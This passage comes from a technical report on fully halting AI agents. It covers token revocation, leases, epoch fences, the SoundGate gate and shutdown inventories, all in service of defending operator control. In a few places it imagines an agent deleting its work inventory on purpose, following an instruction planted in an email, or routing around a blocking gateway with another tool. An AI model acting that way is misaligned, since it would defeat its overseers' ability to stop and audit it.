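Developers who use LangGraph can avoid most of the problem by putting each effect in its own step. In Khan's 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, the approval step ran again every time, but no effect in a separate, completed step occurred twice. Putting the effect after the approval request in the same step also works, because the code doesn't reach it until the manager has decided.

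Separate steps may not prevent duplicate effects if LangGraph crashes while saving. Khan reported a fault in which LangGraph can save a finished step's results and its next checkpoint in either order, even with the setting that should complete each save before the next step. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and its effect while another did not, so a clean result on a test machine doesn't rule out a duplicate on the company's server. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effect, and three proposed code changes would fix the order. An operator who kills a LangGraph process and later resumes the run should therefore check whether the last step had already taken effect.

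### The late fee due on Thursday

The late-fee workflow (item (f)) began its wait at 08:00 on Monday, so the operator has 71 hours from the halt at 09:00 to prevent the charge. Running `temporal workflow terminate` with the workflow's ID, and preferably a reason, which the service stores in the history, reliably ends the wait. The forum answer in *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* covers the same situation, a timed wait followed by an activity, and confirms that the activity never starts.

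Cancelling would normally work too, provided a worker is running and the workflow's code handles the request properly. A paused workflow would still make the charge if somebody later unpaused it.

Suppose the operator instead switches off the only worker at 09:00 on Monday and does nothing else. If somebody restarts it on Wednesday, the workflow still charges the fee on Thursday at 08:00. If the worker stays off until 10:00 on Friday, the timer has already fired 26 hours earlier, so the worker takes the waiting task, replays the history and charges the customer within moments of starting. This could happen even months later, because Temporal workflows have no overall time limit unless a developer sets one.

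After terminating the workflow, the operator confirms that its status is "Terminated" and looks for a schedule or another workflow that could start a new late-fee process for the same invoice. If the operator terminates the workflow after 08:00 on Thursday, the charge may already be in flight. Termination then prevents retries but may not stop the current attempt, so the operator has to look up the charge with the payment provider, as with the unanswered payment in item (a).

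## Revoking the agent's credentials

An operator has to find a cron entry, scheduled email or workflow before cancelling it, but can revoke the agent's credentials without finding the jobs that use them. A receiving system that checks credentials will then refuse any request that carries a revoked one, including requests from jobs nobody knew about. The jobs themselves remain, however, and may work again if somebody gives them new credentials.

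### How a program revokes a token

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, which the program presents with each request to a service. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specify how a program gives up a token:

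1. The program sends the token to the authorization server over an encrypted connection, together with its own login details.
2. The server checks those details and confirms that it issued the token to this program. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The server invalidates the token immediately, although other servers may take some time to receive the change.
4. The server replies with the success code 200.

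The server also replies with 200 if the token was already invalid, so a harness that sends an outdated or mistyped token gets the same reply as one that revokes the right token. If the server replies with 503 (service unavailable), the harness has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

The standard is mainly for programs that no longer need their tokens, for example because the user has logged out. The revocation request must contain the token and come from the program that received it, which makes the standard awkward to use after a halt. If the operator has already destroyed the harness and its only copy of the token, they have to withdraw access through the authorization server's own controls.

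The operator should revoke both the agent's refresh token and its access tokens, because revoking one may leave the other valid. When a program revokes a refresh token, a server that supports revoking access tokens should also invalidate those based on the same permission. When a program revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid.

### How long a revoked token can still work

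Some access tokens are only references to a record at the authorization server, so the receiving system has to check each one with that server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes one way to do this, in which the server reports whether the token is active. To save time, the receiving system may cache the reply and reuse it. If the operator revokes the token just after a check, the receiving system can keep accepting it until the cached reply expires.

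Other access tokens are self-contained. They hold the permissions and the expiry time, with a digital signature that the receiving system can verify without contacting the issuer. Unless the company has built a separate channel for revocations, the receiving system will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

| What the operator revokes | Longest time new requests can still succeed |
|---|---|
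| A token that the receiving system checks with the issuer at every use | The time the change takes to spread among the issuer's servers |
| A token whose check the receiving system caches | The cache time, or the token's remaining lifetime if that is shorter |
| A self-contained access token and its refresh token | The access token's remaining lifetime |
| Only the access token, while the refresh token still works | No fixed limit, because the program can keep obtaining new access tokens |

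Richer notes that sensitive systems can turn caching off, though this increases network traffic and server load. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as another option.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates that a 60-second delay in revocation permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, assumed a rate of 100 calls a second, and many agents will be far slower.

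### Revocations that do not reach every gateway

A company may check its agents' requests at several gateways, which are programs that sit between agents and tools and store their own copies of the agents' permissions. A revocation then has to reach every gateway. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when it reaches only some of them.

One experiment used eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways, and blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers confirmed receiving and storing the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. But in each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls still got through and created a file or a database row. None got through when the link worked. A second set of 16 machines gave identical results.

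The 112 calls are the ones the researchers had assigned to the cut-off gateways, so the test shows what such a fault would do, but not how often it happens.

Liu and colleagues also revoked an agent's access just after its first tool call. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. In another 20 runs, the receiver stored the revocation but did not pass it to the gateways. The agent then made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed files or data. The exact numbers matter less than the finding that a stored revocation did not stop the agent, because the experiment used one model and ten tasks, few of which the agent completed.

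The researchers propose a stricter test for when a revocation is complete. Every gateway on a fixed list must confirm that it has applied the block, and an independent check of the files and databases must find no further effects during a set period. A gateway missing from the list could still let calls through.

### What revocation misses

Even a revocation that reaches every gateway affects only requests that depend on the revoked credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes several kinds of work that continue after the credential is revoked.

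The agent may have used its token to create other credentials before the halt, such as an API key for a helper agent or a login key on a server. Revoking the original token may leave these valid, so the operator has to look for them in the issuers' records.

Many executors also use their own credentials. A queue consumer normally has its own API key for the mail provider, and the agent's credentials were needed only to put the message in the queue. In such cases the operator has to stop the executor or block its credentials, which may interrupt work for other programs.

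Some services check the token when they accept an operation and never check it again. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent reserves something with a provider and queues a message to complete the reservation later. The operator then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a remote worker can still process the message and complete the reservation. To prevent this, the provider would have to check the agent's authority again when the worker tries to complete the reservation, for example by comparing epoch numbers.

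### The 60-minute token issued at 08:40

Suppose the invoicing agent has a self-contained access token, issued at 08:40 and valid for 60 minutes. The operator halts the agent at 09:00 and immediately revokes both this token and its refresh token. Services that verify the access token themselves will still accept it until 09:40.

Suppose also that the consumer uses the agent's token to send the payment reminders in item (c). It sends all 3,000 by 09:05, 35 minutes before the token expires, so the revocation doesn't prevent any of them. If the mail provider instead checked the token with the issuer and cached the reply for 60 seconds, it would start refusing reminders by 09:01, after at most 600 had gone out. The rest would fail, but the consumer could still send any that returned to the queue if somebody gave it a new token.

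The email in item (d) will still go out at 17:00, because the mail provider has already accepted it and won't check the token again. Revoking the token probably won't stop the payment in item (a) either, because the payment provider is likely to have checked the token when the request arrived, about two seconds before the halt.

The access token has expired by the time the nightly job in item (b) runs at 02:00. If the job relies on the agent's credentials, it needs the refresh token to obtain a new access token. The authorization server refuses because the refresh token has been revoked, and the job fails when it tries to use the service. If the operator had revoked only the access token, the job could have run as usual.

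The effect on the cloud function in item (e) and the late fee in item (f) depends on whose credentials they use. If each has its own account, revoking the agent's tokens does not affect either one.

### Leases and heartbeats

Revocation requires a message to reach the issuer and often other systems. A lease needs no such message because the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases for shared computer files in 1989, and the same idea can limit an agent's authority. If the harness renews the lease and the operator's stop command ends the renewals, the agent loses access when the lease expires, even if no revocation gets through. A separate program that keeps renewing the lease would preserve the agent's access, so the stop command has to reach that program as well.

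*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies this to agents that start helper agents. The parent agent's software signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. A helper has to include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the signature with a stored public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact the issuer. Once the parent stops, its helpers lose access within 40 seconds.

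Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, reports that the 40-second limit reduces exposure 90-fold compared with an OAuth token that lasts an hour. Compared with a five-minute credential, the reduction is only 7.5-fold. In a test with 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy, revocation reached all of them within the predicted time. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who steals the parent's signing key, and the scheme can't work until the receiving services add the heartbeat check.

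Short leases also cause accidental stops. If a network fault keeps heartbeats from reaching a helper, the service refuses the helper as it would after a real revocation. If a lease lasts for time L and is renewed at intervals of h, it has at least L − h left when the network fails, so the agent will keep its access through any outage shorter than that. After a deliberate stop, the agent can keep acting for up to L. With a 40-second lease renewed every 10 seconds, the agent is certain to survive only outages of less than 30 seconds. To survive a five-minute outage, it needs a lease of more than five minutes, and an operator who stops it may have to wait that long.

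Deochake suggests preparing heartbeats in advance, sending them by several routes and allowing a grace period. He reports that these measures cut wrongful refusals to 0.01% even with extreme packet loss. Using several routes helps without weakening the stop, but a grace period lets a stopped agent act for longer. How long the grace period should be depends on the work. Some financial exchanges cancel a trader's orders when the connection drops. But an agent that loses access halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in two places.

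### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent shares an account with other programs, revoking that account's credentials stops those programs too. An operator may therefore hesitate to revoke them, and the agent's leftover work continues in the meantime. The same problem arises when an agent acts under a person's identity, because blocking that identity may stop the person's own work.

If each agent has its own identity, the operator can block one without blocking the others. In tests reported in *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway revoked three attacking agents' access while other agents kept theirs, but in another test it revoked a legitimate agent's access by mistake.

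The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a design that gives an agent a new identity for each task and never reuses it. Tokens last five minutes by default, and the agent can renew them only up to a limit. The operator can revoke one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or all tokens in a chain of delegation, which is useful when the agent has passed work to helpers. Even a five-minute token could last long enough for the consumer in the invoicing example to send every reminder.

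Separate identities don't fully solve the problem of shared workers. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker that acts under two independent authorities when the operator wants to withdraw only one. Deleting the worker would stop valid work, while leaving it alone could let the unwanted work continue. In their design, the system records which authority each piece of work relies on. Work that relied on the withdrawn authority can continue only if the other authority is sufficient alone and the system explicitly switches the work to it.

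### Products that block an agent's access

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft says an operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, one agent or an entire customer account. The company also advertises a hard stop, as well as a soft stop that it says lets in-flight work finish.

In its marketing, MuleSoft claims that the product instantly revokes an agent's tokens, blocks the credentials the agent relies on and keeps working even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* attributes the claim about evasion to the company and doesn't report a test of it.

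The setup instructions in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describe how to block an agent's identity at model proxies, which are gateways that carry requests to language models. An administrator has to apply the block to each proxy separately, and the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. Each agent needs a registered identity, and a person has to review a flagged agent before quarantining it. The instructions include no step for revoking tokens at a bank or mail provider.

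The block halts an agent that can reach its model only through these proxies. It wouldn't stop a cron job or queue consumer that never calls a model. MuleSoft's claim that automated retries become "completely inert" is plausible for requests that pass through a protected proxy, but the instructions don't support the claim for leftover work elsewhere.

According to Okta, using its kill switch for AI agents requires an administrator to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server by hand. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorization server could also cut off other programs that use it. Okta doesn't yet offer automatic triggers, and advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and write a procedure for staff to follow.

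## Refusing late requests at the receiving system

Revoking an agent's credentials does not stop a queue consumer that has its own key for the mail provider. A fence can block the consumer's late requests, because the receiving system checks whose authority a request relies on as well as who delivers it. The agent's authority has a number attached to it, called an epoch, which the operator raises when stopping the agent. The receiving system then refuses any request with a lower number.

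### How a fence works

For an agent whose current epoch is 7, the fence works as follows:

1. A central record lists the agent's epoch as 7. Everything the agent sends, queues or schedules carries the agent's name and this number, and any program that handles the request later passes both on unchanged.
2. To stop the agent, the operator raises the number in the central record to 8. Nobody can obtain new permissions under epoch 7 from then on.
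3. The stop command sends the new number to each receiving system, which stores 8 as the lowest epoch it will accept from this agent. The number has to survive a restart.
4. When a request arrives, the receiving system compares its epoch with the stored minimum. It refuses a request that carries 7. The comparison and the effect belong to the same transaction, a group of steps that a database completes together or not at all.

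Raising the epoch to 8 doesn't permit anyone to act under epoch 8. In Zhu and Wang's design, an operator who wants to restart the agent has to issue a new permission separately. The epoch also needs a digital signature or similar protection, or a leftover program could relabel its requests with the new epoch.

News of the stop reaches receiving systems at different times, and a request that arrives before a system has stored the new number still takes effect. Whether a request came before or after the fence depends only on the order of events at the system receiving it, so the systems' clocks don't have to agree.

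An epoch check at the entrance to a queue keeps out new messages, but only a check where messages take effect also stops those already in the queue.

### Fencing tokens in distributed locking

The idea comes from distributed locking, which ensures that only one of several programs changes a shared file at a time. Such locks usually lapse after a set time, so a crashed program cannot keep one forever. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes how this can go wrong. One program takes the lock and then freezes, perhaps while its runtime clears unused memory. The lock lapses, and a second program takes it and changes the file. The first program then resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites the file. The database HBase used to have this fault.

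Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lock and increases every time. If the first program has token 33 and the second has 34, each sends its token with its write. Once the storage server has processed a write with 34, it refuses any write with 33. Random identifiers would not work as tokens, because the server could not determine which was older.

Some products include the technique. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, offers a lock with fencing tokens and refers readers to Kleppmann's post and to Google's paper on its lock service, Chubby. The code for etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate with each other, includes a small demonstration in which a storage program checks the token on each request.

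The command that stops an agent also has to send the new number to the receiving system. In Kleppmann's example, the storage server gets the new number from the second program's write, and it would still accept token 33 until that write arrives. A halted agent may have no successor, so a request with epoch 8 may never arrive.

### Why the check and the effect belong together

A receiving system that checks the epoch first and acts afterwards can still let a late request through. Suppose the company's mail gateway, a program that passes emails to the mail provider, works this way:

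| Time | Event at the mail gateway |
|---|---|
| 09:00:01.8 | One process finds that the minimum epoch is 7 and approves a reminder stamped 7 |
| 09:00:01.9 | The process freezes before sending the reminder |
| 09:00:02.0 | Another process stores 8 as the new minimum, and the operator sees that the fence is in place |
| 09:00:03.5 | The first process resumes and sends the reminder |

Checking again just before sending makes a late request less likely but doesn't rule it out, because, as Kleppmann points out, a program can freeze between its last check and its write. The network can also delay a request after it is sent, which no check by the sender can prevent. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

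The gateway uses a single transaction to lock the stored epoch while it processes the reminder. If the reminder comes first, the change to epoch 8 waits until that processing is finished. If the change comes first, the gateway refuses the reminder.

A bank can put the check and the effect in one transaction when the effect is a change to its own records. A mail gateway can't do this because the email leaves its system. It could record the decision to send and then hand over the email, but a few emails may then leave just after the fence is in place. It could instead keep the epoch locked until the mail provider accepts the email. No email then leaves after the fence, but a slow provider delays the stop.

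### The reminders stamped epoch 7

Suppose the consumer in the invoicing example sends its reminders through such a gateway, and the agent stamped all 3,000 with epoch 7 when it queued them. The operator's stop raises the epoch to 8 at 09:00:00, and the gateway stores the new number two seconds later. By then the consumer has sent about 20 reminders. It continues through the queue at 10 a second, and the gateway refuses the remaining 2,980, the last of them at about 09:05. When the operator instead paused the consumer at 09:02, 1,200 reminders went out.

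This works even if the operator never finds the queue. The refused reminders may end up in a dead-letter queue, but they still carry epoch 7, so the receiving system will refuse them again if an engineer resends them a month later. If the company wants some of them sent, a person can reissue them under a new permission.

The gateway can refuse the emails only if the consumer passes on the agent's stamp. If the consumer builds each email from scratch and labels it with the consumer's own identity, the gateway has no basis for refusing them. Similarly, a payment gateway can refuse the late fee in item (f) on Thursday only if the workflow has kept epoch 7 throughout its three-day wait.

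### Seven late-effect runs

Zhu and Wang tested their design with a worker process that had scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. In each basic run, the worker acknowledged a cancellation from the test program, then attempted the effect anyway. The runs differed in what else happened after the worker scheduled the effect.

| Runs | Measures taken | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cancellation only | Accepted |
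| 1 | Cancellation, and a higher epoch in the central record | Accepted |
| 2 | The same, plus a fence at the receiving system | Refused |
| 1 | Central change and fence, then a restart from the saved records | Refused |
| 1 | Central change and fence, then an attempt by a process that had opened the old records | Refused |

The run with only the central change is the most useful for an operator. The central record showed that the old authority had ended, but the receiving system had no fence and accepted the effect. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with revocations that a receiver stored but did not pass on to its gateways. The last run tests the gap in the timeline. The process had opened the records before the stop, but it had to reload them under a lock before acting, so it found the fence.

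Seven runs without real providers show very little about live services. The "effects" were entries in a local file, and the test made no network requests or payments. Zhu and Wang wrote both the worker and the receiving system, and fixed the expected outcome of each run in advance. The runs show that their program follows its rules when events happen in the tested orders. They don't show whether a bank or mail provider could add such a check, or how often the new epoch would fail to reach the provider.

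The seven runs belong to a set of 17. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and detected all 44 logs that the researchers had altered to test it. These checks make a bookkeeping error less likely but don't show that the test is realistic.

### How SoundGate decides

SoundGate, the remedy Khan built for the failures he found in agent frameworks, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool acts on the outside world, a few lines of code around the tool, called a wrapper, describe the effect to the gate. The description gives the run, a request key for the effect, and whether a person has to approve it. The tool acts only if the gate answers "release". The gate applies its rules in this order:

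1. If the operator has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the effect. This is the fence.
2. If the gate has already released an effect with the same run and key, it refuses this one as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the effect, the gate refuses it again.
4. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, the gate releases the effect.

SoundGate keeps a list of cancelled runs instead of comparing epochs. With a list, the operator can stop one run without stopping the agent's other runs, whereas raising the epoch also stops runs the operator doesn't know about. Cancelling a run discards any effects held for approval, so clicking Approve afterwards does nothing.

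A hold delays only one effect, so the agent can keep reading a database while an email waits for approval. Holds have no time limit, but a company can add a program that rejects a held effect after a deadline. Khan tested this with a half-second limit, and the gate refused an approval that arrived after the automatic rejection.

If the wrapper can't reach the gate, it refuses the effect, so a gate outage stops the agent's outside work. Khan considers this the right choice for actions that can't be undone. The gate can also save each decision to disk before answering. When Khan killed and restarted the gate in this mode, it still refused duplicates and late requests from cancelled runs.

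SoundGate narrows the gap in the timeline but doesn't close it, because the gate's answer and the tool's action are separate steps. If a tool freezes after receiving "release" and the operator then cancels the run, the tool will still act when it resumes. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall an effect it has released. If the tool instead crashes at that point, it has not acted, but the gate refuses the retry as a duplicate, so somebody has to check with the provider whether the effect happened.

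### Results and cost on six frameworks

Khan repeated his framework tests with every effect going through SoundGate, and the gate prevented all the failures he had found. There had been three kinds of failure each in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft's framework, and two each in LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI's SDK and CrewAI. The results were the same in five repetitions. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and Khan did not have to change any framework's code. The gate also worked on Temporal, where it held back an effect during an approval wait.

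A gate that refused everything would prevent the same failures, so Khan also measured whether SoundGate obstructs legitimate work. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, the gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Eight of the 20 episodes scored differently with the gate than without it, three higher and five lower. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

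In a separate load test, the gate saved every decision to disk while 128 clients sent requests at once. It handled 11,984 admissions a second on one workstation, with a median wait of about 7 milliseconds. A single client, with decisions still saved to disk, waited about 10 milliseconds. These delays add little to a payment that takes 200 milliseconds. Finding every tool that needs a wrapper is a larger burden than the delay.

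### What Khan proved and what he tested

Khan used mathematical proof to check a simplified model of the gate's rules, and relied mainly on tests to show that the gate program behaves like the model.

| Claim | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules hold when requests arrive one at a time | Proof with the tool Verus | Proof about the model |
| The rules hold when requests overlap | Search of every possible state in small cases, up to about 75 million states | Exhaustive check of the model |
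| The rules hold for any number of runs and effects | Proof with the tool TLAPS | Proof about the model |
| The program gives the same answers as the model | 12 million random operations without a difference, plus every state of a very small case | Test of the program |
| The program handles competing threads correctly | Search of the possible orderings in three small cases | Exhaustive check of the program in those cases |
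| Every effect goes through the gate | None | Assumption |

The work found two faults that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have let the gate release the same effect twice. The proofs do not cover the network, the disk, the compiler or a version of the gate that runs on several machines. They also cover only the gate's answers, so a wrapper that ignores a refusal would still act.

### Effects that bypass the gate

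The main objection to any gate is that it works only for effects that pass through it. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool can send emails after a stop and the gate will have no record of them. Wrapping every tool might seem to require as much care as repairing every framework. Khan accepts that every effect must pass through the gate, a condition computer security calls complete mediation, and does not claim to have proved that a company will meet it.

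Khan replies that the operating system can enforce this. On Linux, an administrator can run the agent's tools in an environment where the gate is the only network address they can reach. If a tool has no wrapper, its first attempt to contact anything else fails with an error, so the developer sees a broken tool instead of an email going out unnoticed. Khan ran all five Python frameworks in such an environment, and the gate passed the same tests as before. Other Linux controls can stop tools from writing to shared files or sending messages to other programs on the machine. He also offers a program that searches code for unwrapped tools, but it misses indirect calls and code inside other companies' packages.

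Khan's second objection is that the original failures happened because effects ran despite the framework's pause, so they might also run despite the gate. He answers that the framework's scheduler did not apply the pause, whereas the wrapper is part of the tool. Whatever the scheduler does, the line that sends the email comes after the line that waits for the gate's response.

The reply is convincing for tools that run where the company can confine them, although Khan has shown it only on Linux. But a tool that can reach only the gate can't contact the mail provider even after a release, so some program at the permitted address has to send the email for it. Khan's confined tests didn't face this problem because they needed no outside service.

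Leftover work is a harder problem because much of it runs outside the confined environment. Suppose the invoicing agent's tool sends a request to queue 3,000 reminders, and the gate allows it. The consumer, on another machine, then sends the emails without going through the gate. Cancelling the run at 09:00 would not stop the consumer. The company needs a check in front of the mail provider, where the consumer's requests also arrive, as well as one in front of the agent. The same applies to cron jobs and cloud functions.

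### Third parties that offer no check

An operator can't expect most outside companies to store an agent's epoch, but it can put a proxy in front of their services. The mail gateway in the invoicing example is such a proxy. It holds the only key to the mail provider's service, so the consumer and every other program have to send their requests through it. The operator should replace the old key when introducing the proxy, because a forgotten script might still have a copy and could use it to bypass the proxy. The proxy can refuse a request only before forwarding it.

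If the third party enforces expiry times, the sender can give each request a short one. The third party will then also refuse requests that left the company before the stop but arrive after they expire. If a request is valid for 60 seconds and the two clocks differ by at most 5 seconds, the third party will accept it for no more than 65 seconds after the sender creates it. The stop must also prevent leftover programs from creating new requests with later expiry times. Zhu and Wang count an expiry as evidence of a stop only if the time source is trustworthy and the possible clock error has a known limit.

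An expiry time limits when the third party can accept a request, but not when it finishes the work, so a 60-second limit would not have stopped the email in item (d).

Some services split an action into two steps, which gives the operator another chance to refuse. A card payment, for example, often begins with an authorisation that reserves the money, and a later capture takes it. Khan suggests checking each step separately and requiring a person's approval for the step that can't be reversed. If the operator stops the agent between the two, the gate refuses the capture. The reservation remains until somebody cancels it or it lapses.

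Zhu and Wang show that when a third party offers no fence, no reliable expiry and no way to look up its pending work, an operator cannot tell from outside whether the agent's work there has ended. They compare a provider that has nothing left to do with one that holds a delayed task. If both look the same from outside, any method that declares the first finished will also declare the second finished. After stopping the agent, the operator can only record the status as unknown, and must therefore decide whether that is acceptable before giving an agent access to such a service.

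## Finding the remaining work and confirming that it has stopped

Fences and revoked credentials can block requests from jobs that nobody has found, but only at systems that check them. For everything else, the operator needs a list of what the agent left behind, a way to cancel each item, and evidence that the cancellations worked. *AgentStripes* (2026), a model for grading how mature an AI agent is, has one criterion that somebody can pause or stop a run from outside, and a separate one for emergency stops, which requires that halting the agent "actually stops the ongoing work".

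### What an inventory should contain

An inventory is a list of the work an agent has started or arranged. In Lu's shutdown design, the agent's environment keeps an inventory of started, delegated and scheduled work and the permissions that this work relies on. A useful entry has six fields, shown here for the email due at 17:00 in the invoicing example.

| Field | Use in a shutdown | Entry for the email |
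|---|---|---|
| Executor | Which system to contact | The mail provider |
| Identifier | How to find the item there | The batch ID |
| Trigger | How much time is left | 17:00 today |
| Authority | Which permission to withdraw, and whether a fence will recognise the item | Invoicing agent, epoch 7 |
| Parent | Which run or job created the item | The agent's run that began at 08:30 |
| How to cancel | The command, the credential it needs and the cut-off | Cancel the batch with the company's own key by 16:50 |

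The parent field lets the operator follow a chain of delegation by looking up everything the halted run created, then everything those items created, and so on. Without this field, a cron job set up by a helper agent looks unrelated to the agent that started the helper.

The harness should write a job's entry on the list before it creates the job. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps leaves a job that will run without appearing on the list. When the entry is written first, a crash can at worst leave an entry for a job that doesn't exist, which the operator can check with the executor. Many executors issue an identifier only after accepting a job, so the harness has to add it to the entry afterwards.

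Sharma and Shah propose that an agent's system refuse actions with outside effects whenever its audit log is unavailable. If the same rule is applied to an inventory of work, the harness doesn't start work it can't record. Their log records each action's sequence number, task and parameters, along with a summary of the result. They also point out that an operating system's own logs don't connect a process to the agent's action unless the harness passes the action's identifier to every program it starts.

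### Keeping the inventory out of the agent's reach

Lu requires that agents be unable to change either the records or the shutdown controls. An agent could damage an inventory by accident, for example by deleting a folder while clearing disk space. It could also do so on purpose, either because an attacker planted an instruction in an email it read or because it treated the cancellation of a job as an obstacle to its task. The harness or a gateway should therefore write the inventory to storage that the agent's tools can't reach. Sharma and Shah make their log append-only, so programs can add entries but not alter earlier ones.

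A protected inventory can still be incomplete. For example, an agent with shell access can write and run a script that adds a cron job. The harness records that the script ran, but not that it created the job.

### Recording work at creation or searching for it later

Without an inventory, the operator has to search every executor the agent might have used, which takes time if there are many. A search can find jobs that the harness never recorded, but only in systems the operator thinks of and has permission to inspect. If several programs share an account, the search may not show which one created a job.

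An inventory is available immediately and contains details that a search may not find, such as the batch ID that SendGrid doesn't return. But it misses work created by other routes, including work that an executor starts later by itself. It also goes out of date as jobs finish or people delete them.

The operator should check both the inventory and the executor, and investigate any differences. If an item is in the inventory but not at the executor, it may have finished, so the operator should check whether its effect occurred. If an item is at the executor but not in the inventory, the agent had a way to submit work without it being recorded, and may have used it more than once.

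Lu notes that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks, such as backups running under the same account.

### The order of a shutdown

Lu's design and Sharma and Shah's termination rules together cover most of what a shutdown has to do. With fences added, a sensible order is:

1. **Block new work.** The gateway between the agent and its tools refuses requests to create jobs, messages, credentials or helper agents. The operator then takes the inventory, which can no longer grow by that route.
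2. **Disable triggers.** The operator turns off schedules and event subscriptions, starting with those due soonest. This step has to come before the halt because the agent's silence may itself be a trigger. If other systems depend on the agent, Lu has a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.
3. **Install fences.** The fences block late requests from jobs that are missing from the inventory.
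4. **Halt the agent.** The harness ends the loop.
5. **Cancel what is listed.** The operator cancels each item, including helper agents' tasks and any saved instructions or settings that could restart the work. Revoking the agent's remaining credentials comes last, because some providers accept a cancellation only from the account that scheduled the item.
6. **Check independently.** A separate program looks for anything that is still running, pending or permitted.

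Halting the agent is the fourth step, but if software carries out the first three, the delay can be only seconds, and the agent cannot create work through the gateway in that time. The delay should still be short, because an agent whose requests suddenly fail may look for a way around the gateway. Lu describes agents that respond to a failed attempt by planning again and trying another tool. If the agent is already doing serious harm by a route the operator can't block, the operator should halt it first and accept the risk of setting off a silence trigger.

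The fifth step may also involve other agents. Lu says that if another agent has read the halted agent's saved instructions and begun work on them, that work may need to stop too. Sharma and Shah treat withdrawing authority through a chain of agents as an open research problem.

### A payment missed by listing too early

Suppose the operator of the invoicing agent takes the list before blocking new work:

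| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59:50 | The operator lists the agent's work and finds five items |
| 08:59:58 | The agent sends the payment request, item (a) |
| 09:00:00 | The operator blocks new work and halts the agent |
| 09:00:30 | The operator finishes cancelling the five items |

Every cancellation succeeds, so the shutdown appears complete, but nobody asks the payment provider about the sixth item. The operator would also miss a cron job created in the same ten seconds, and that job could run for months.

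If the operator had blocked new work at 08:59:50 and then taken the list, the gateway would have refused the payment request. A request that got through just before the block would still have an entry, because the harness writes the entry before sending anything.

### Checking by a separate program

The program that carries out a shutdown shouldn't be the only one to check it. If the program mistakes an accepted cancellation request for a completed cancellation, its report will repeat the error. Lu therefore assigns the check to an independent verifier, and neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change the verifier's criteria or supporting records.

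Lu argues that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than doing the agent's task. A program can find out whether a process is running or a token still works without understanding invoices. The checking program should get its evidence from the executors and from the places where effects appear, such as the mail provider's delivery log, rather than from the shutdown program's report.

The verifier records what it checked, the evidence it used and any questions it couldn't settle. A successful check confirms only the conditions it covered, and somebody has to repeat it when the relevant configuration changes. In an emergency, Lu has the verifier look for remaining work after the shutdown, so that the check doesn't delay the shutdown. Before the agent restarts, people have to review any saved state that it will reuse.

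### Two empty queues and a message between them

Even accurate reports from every system can give a false result when combined. Suppose a verifier checks the reminder queue and the company's mail gateway:

1. At 09:03:00, the queue system sends its last reminder to the gateway and deletes its own copy.
2. At 09:03:01, the queue system reports that it is empty, which is true.
3. In the same second, the gateway reports that it has nothing waiting, which is also true.
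4. At 09:03:02, the reminder arrives at the gateway.

Zhu and Wang use this kind of case to prove that separate reports of "nothing left" don't establish that the whole system has finished. The verifier also has to account for messages in transit. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s as termination detection, the problem of detecting when a computation spread over many machines has ended.

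Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) gave a solution for a computation that one machine starts by sending tasks to others, which may pass parts of them on. Each task message must eventually receive one signal in return. Every machine keeps two counts:

- C is the number of task messages it has received but not yet answered with a signal.
- D is the number of task messages it has sent for which no signal has come back.

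A machine that still has work to hand out keeps C above zero. It may send its last signal only when D is zero, and that signal goes to the machine whose message first made it active. Suppose the starting machine gives a task to machine X, which passes parts of it to machines Y and Z. When Y finishes, it signals X. X still has D = 1, so it can't yet answer the starting machine. X sends its signal only after Z has also signalled and X has finished its own part. The starting machine's D then falls to zero.

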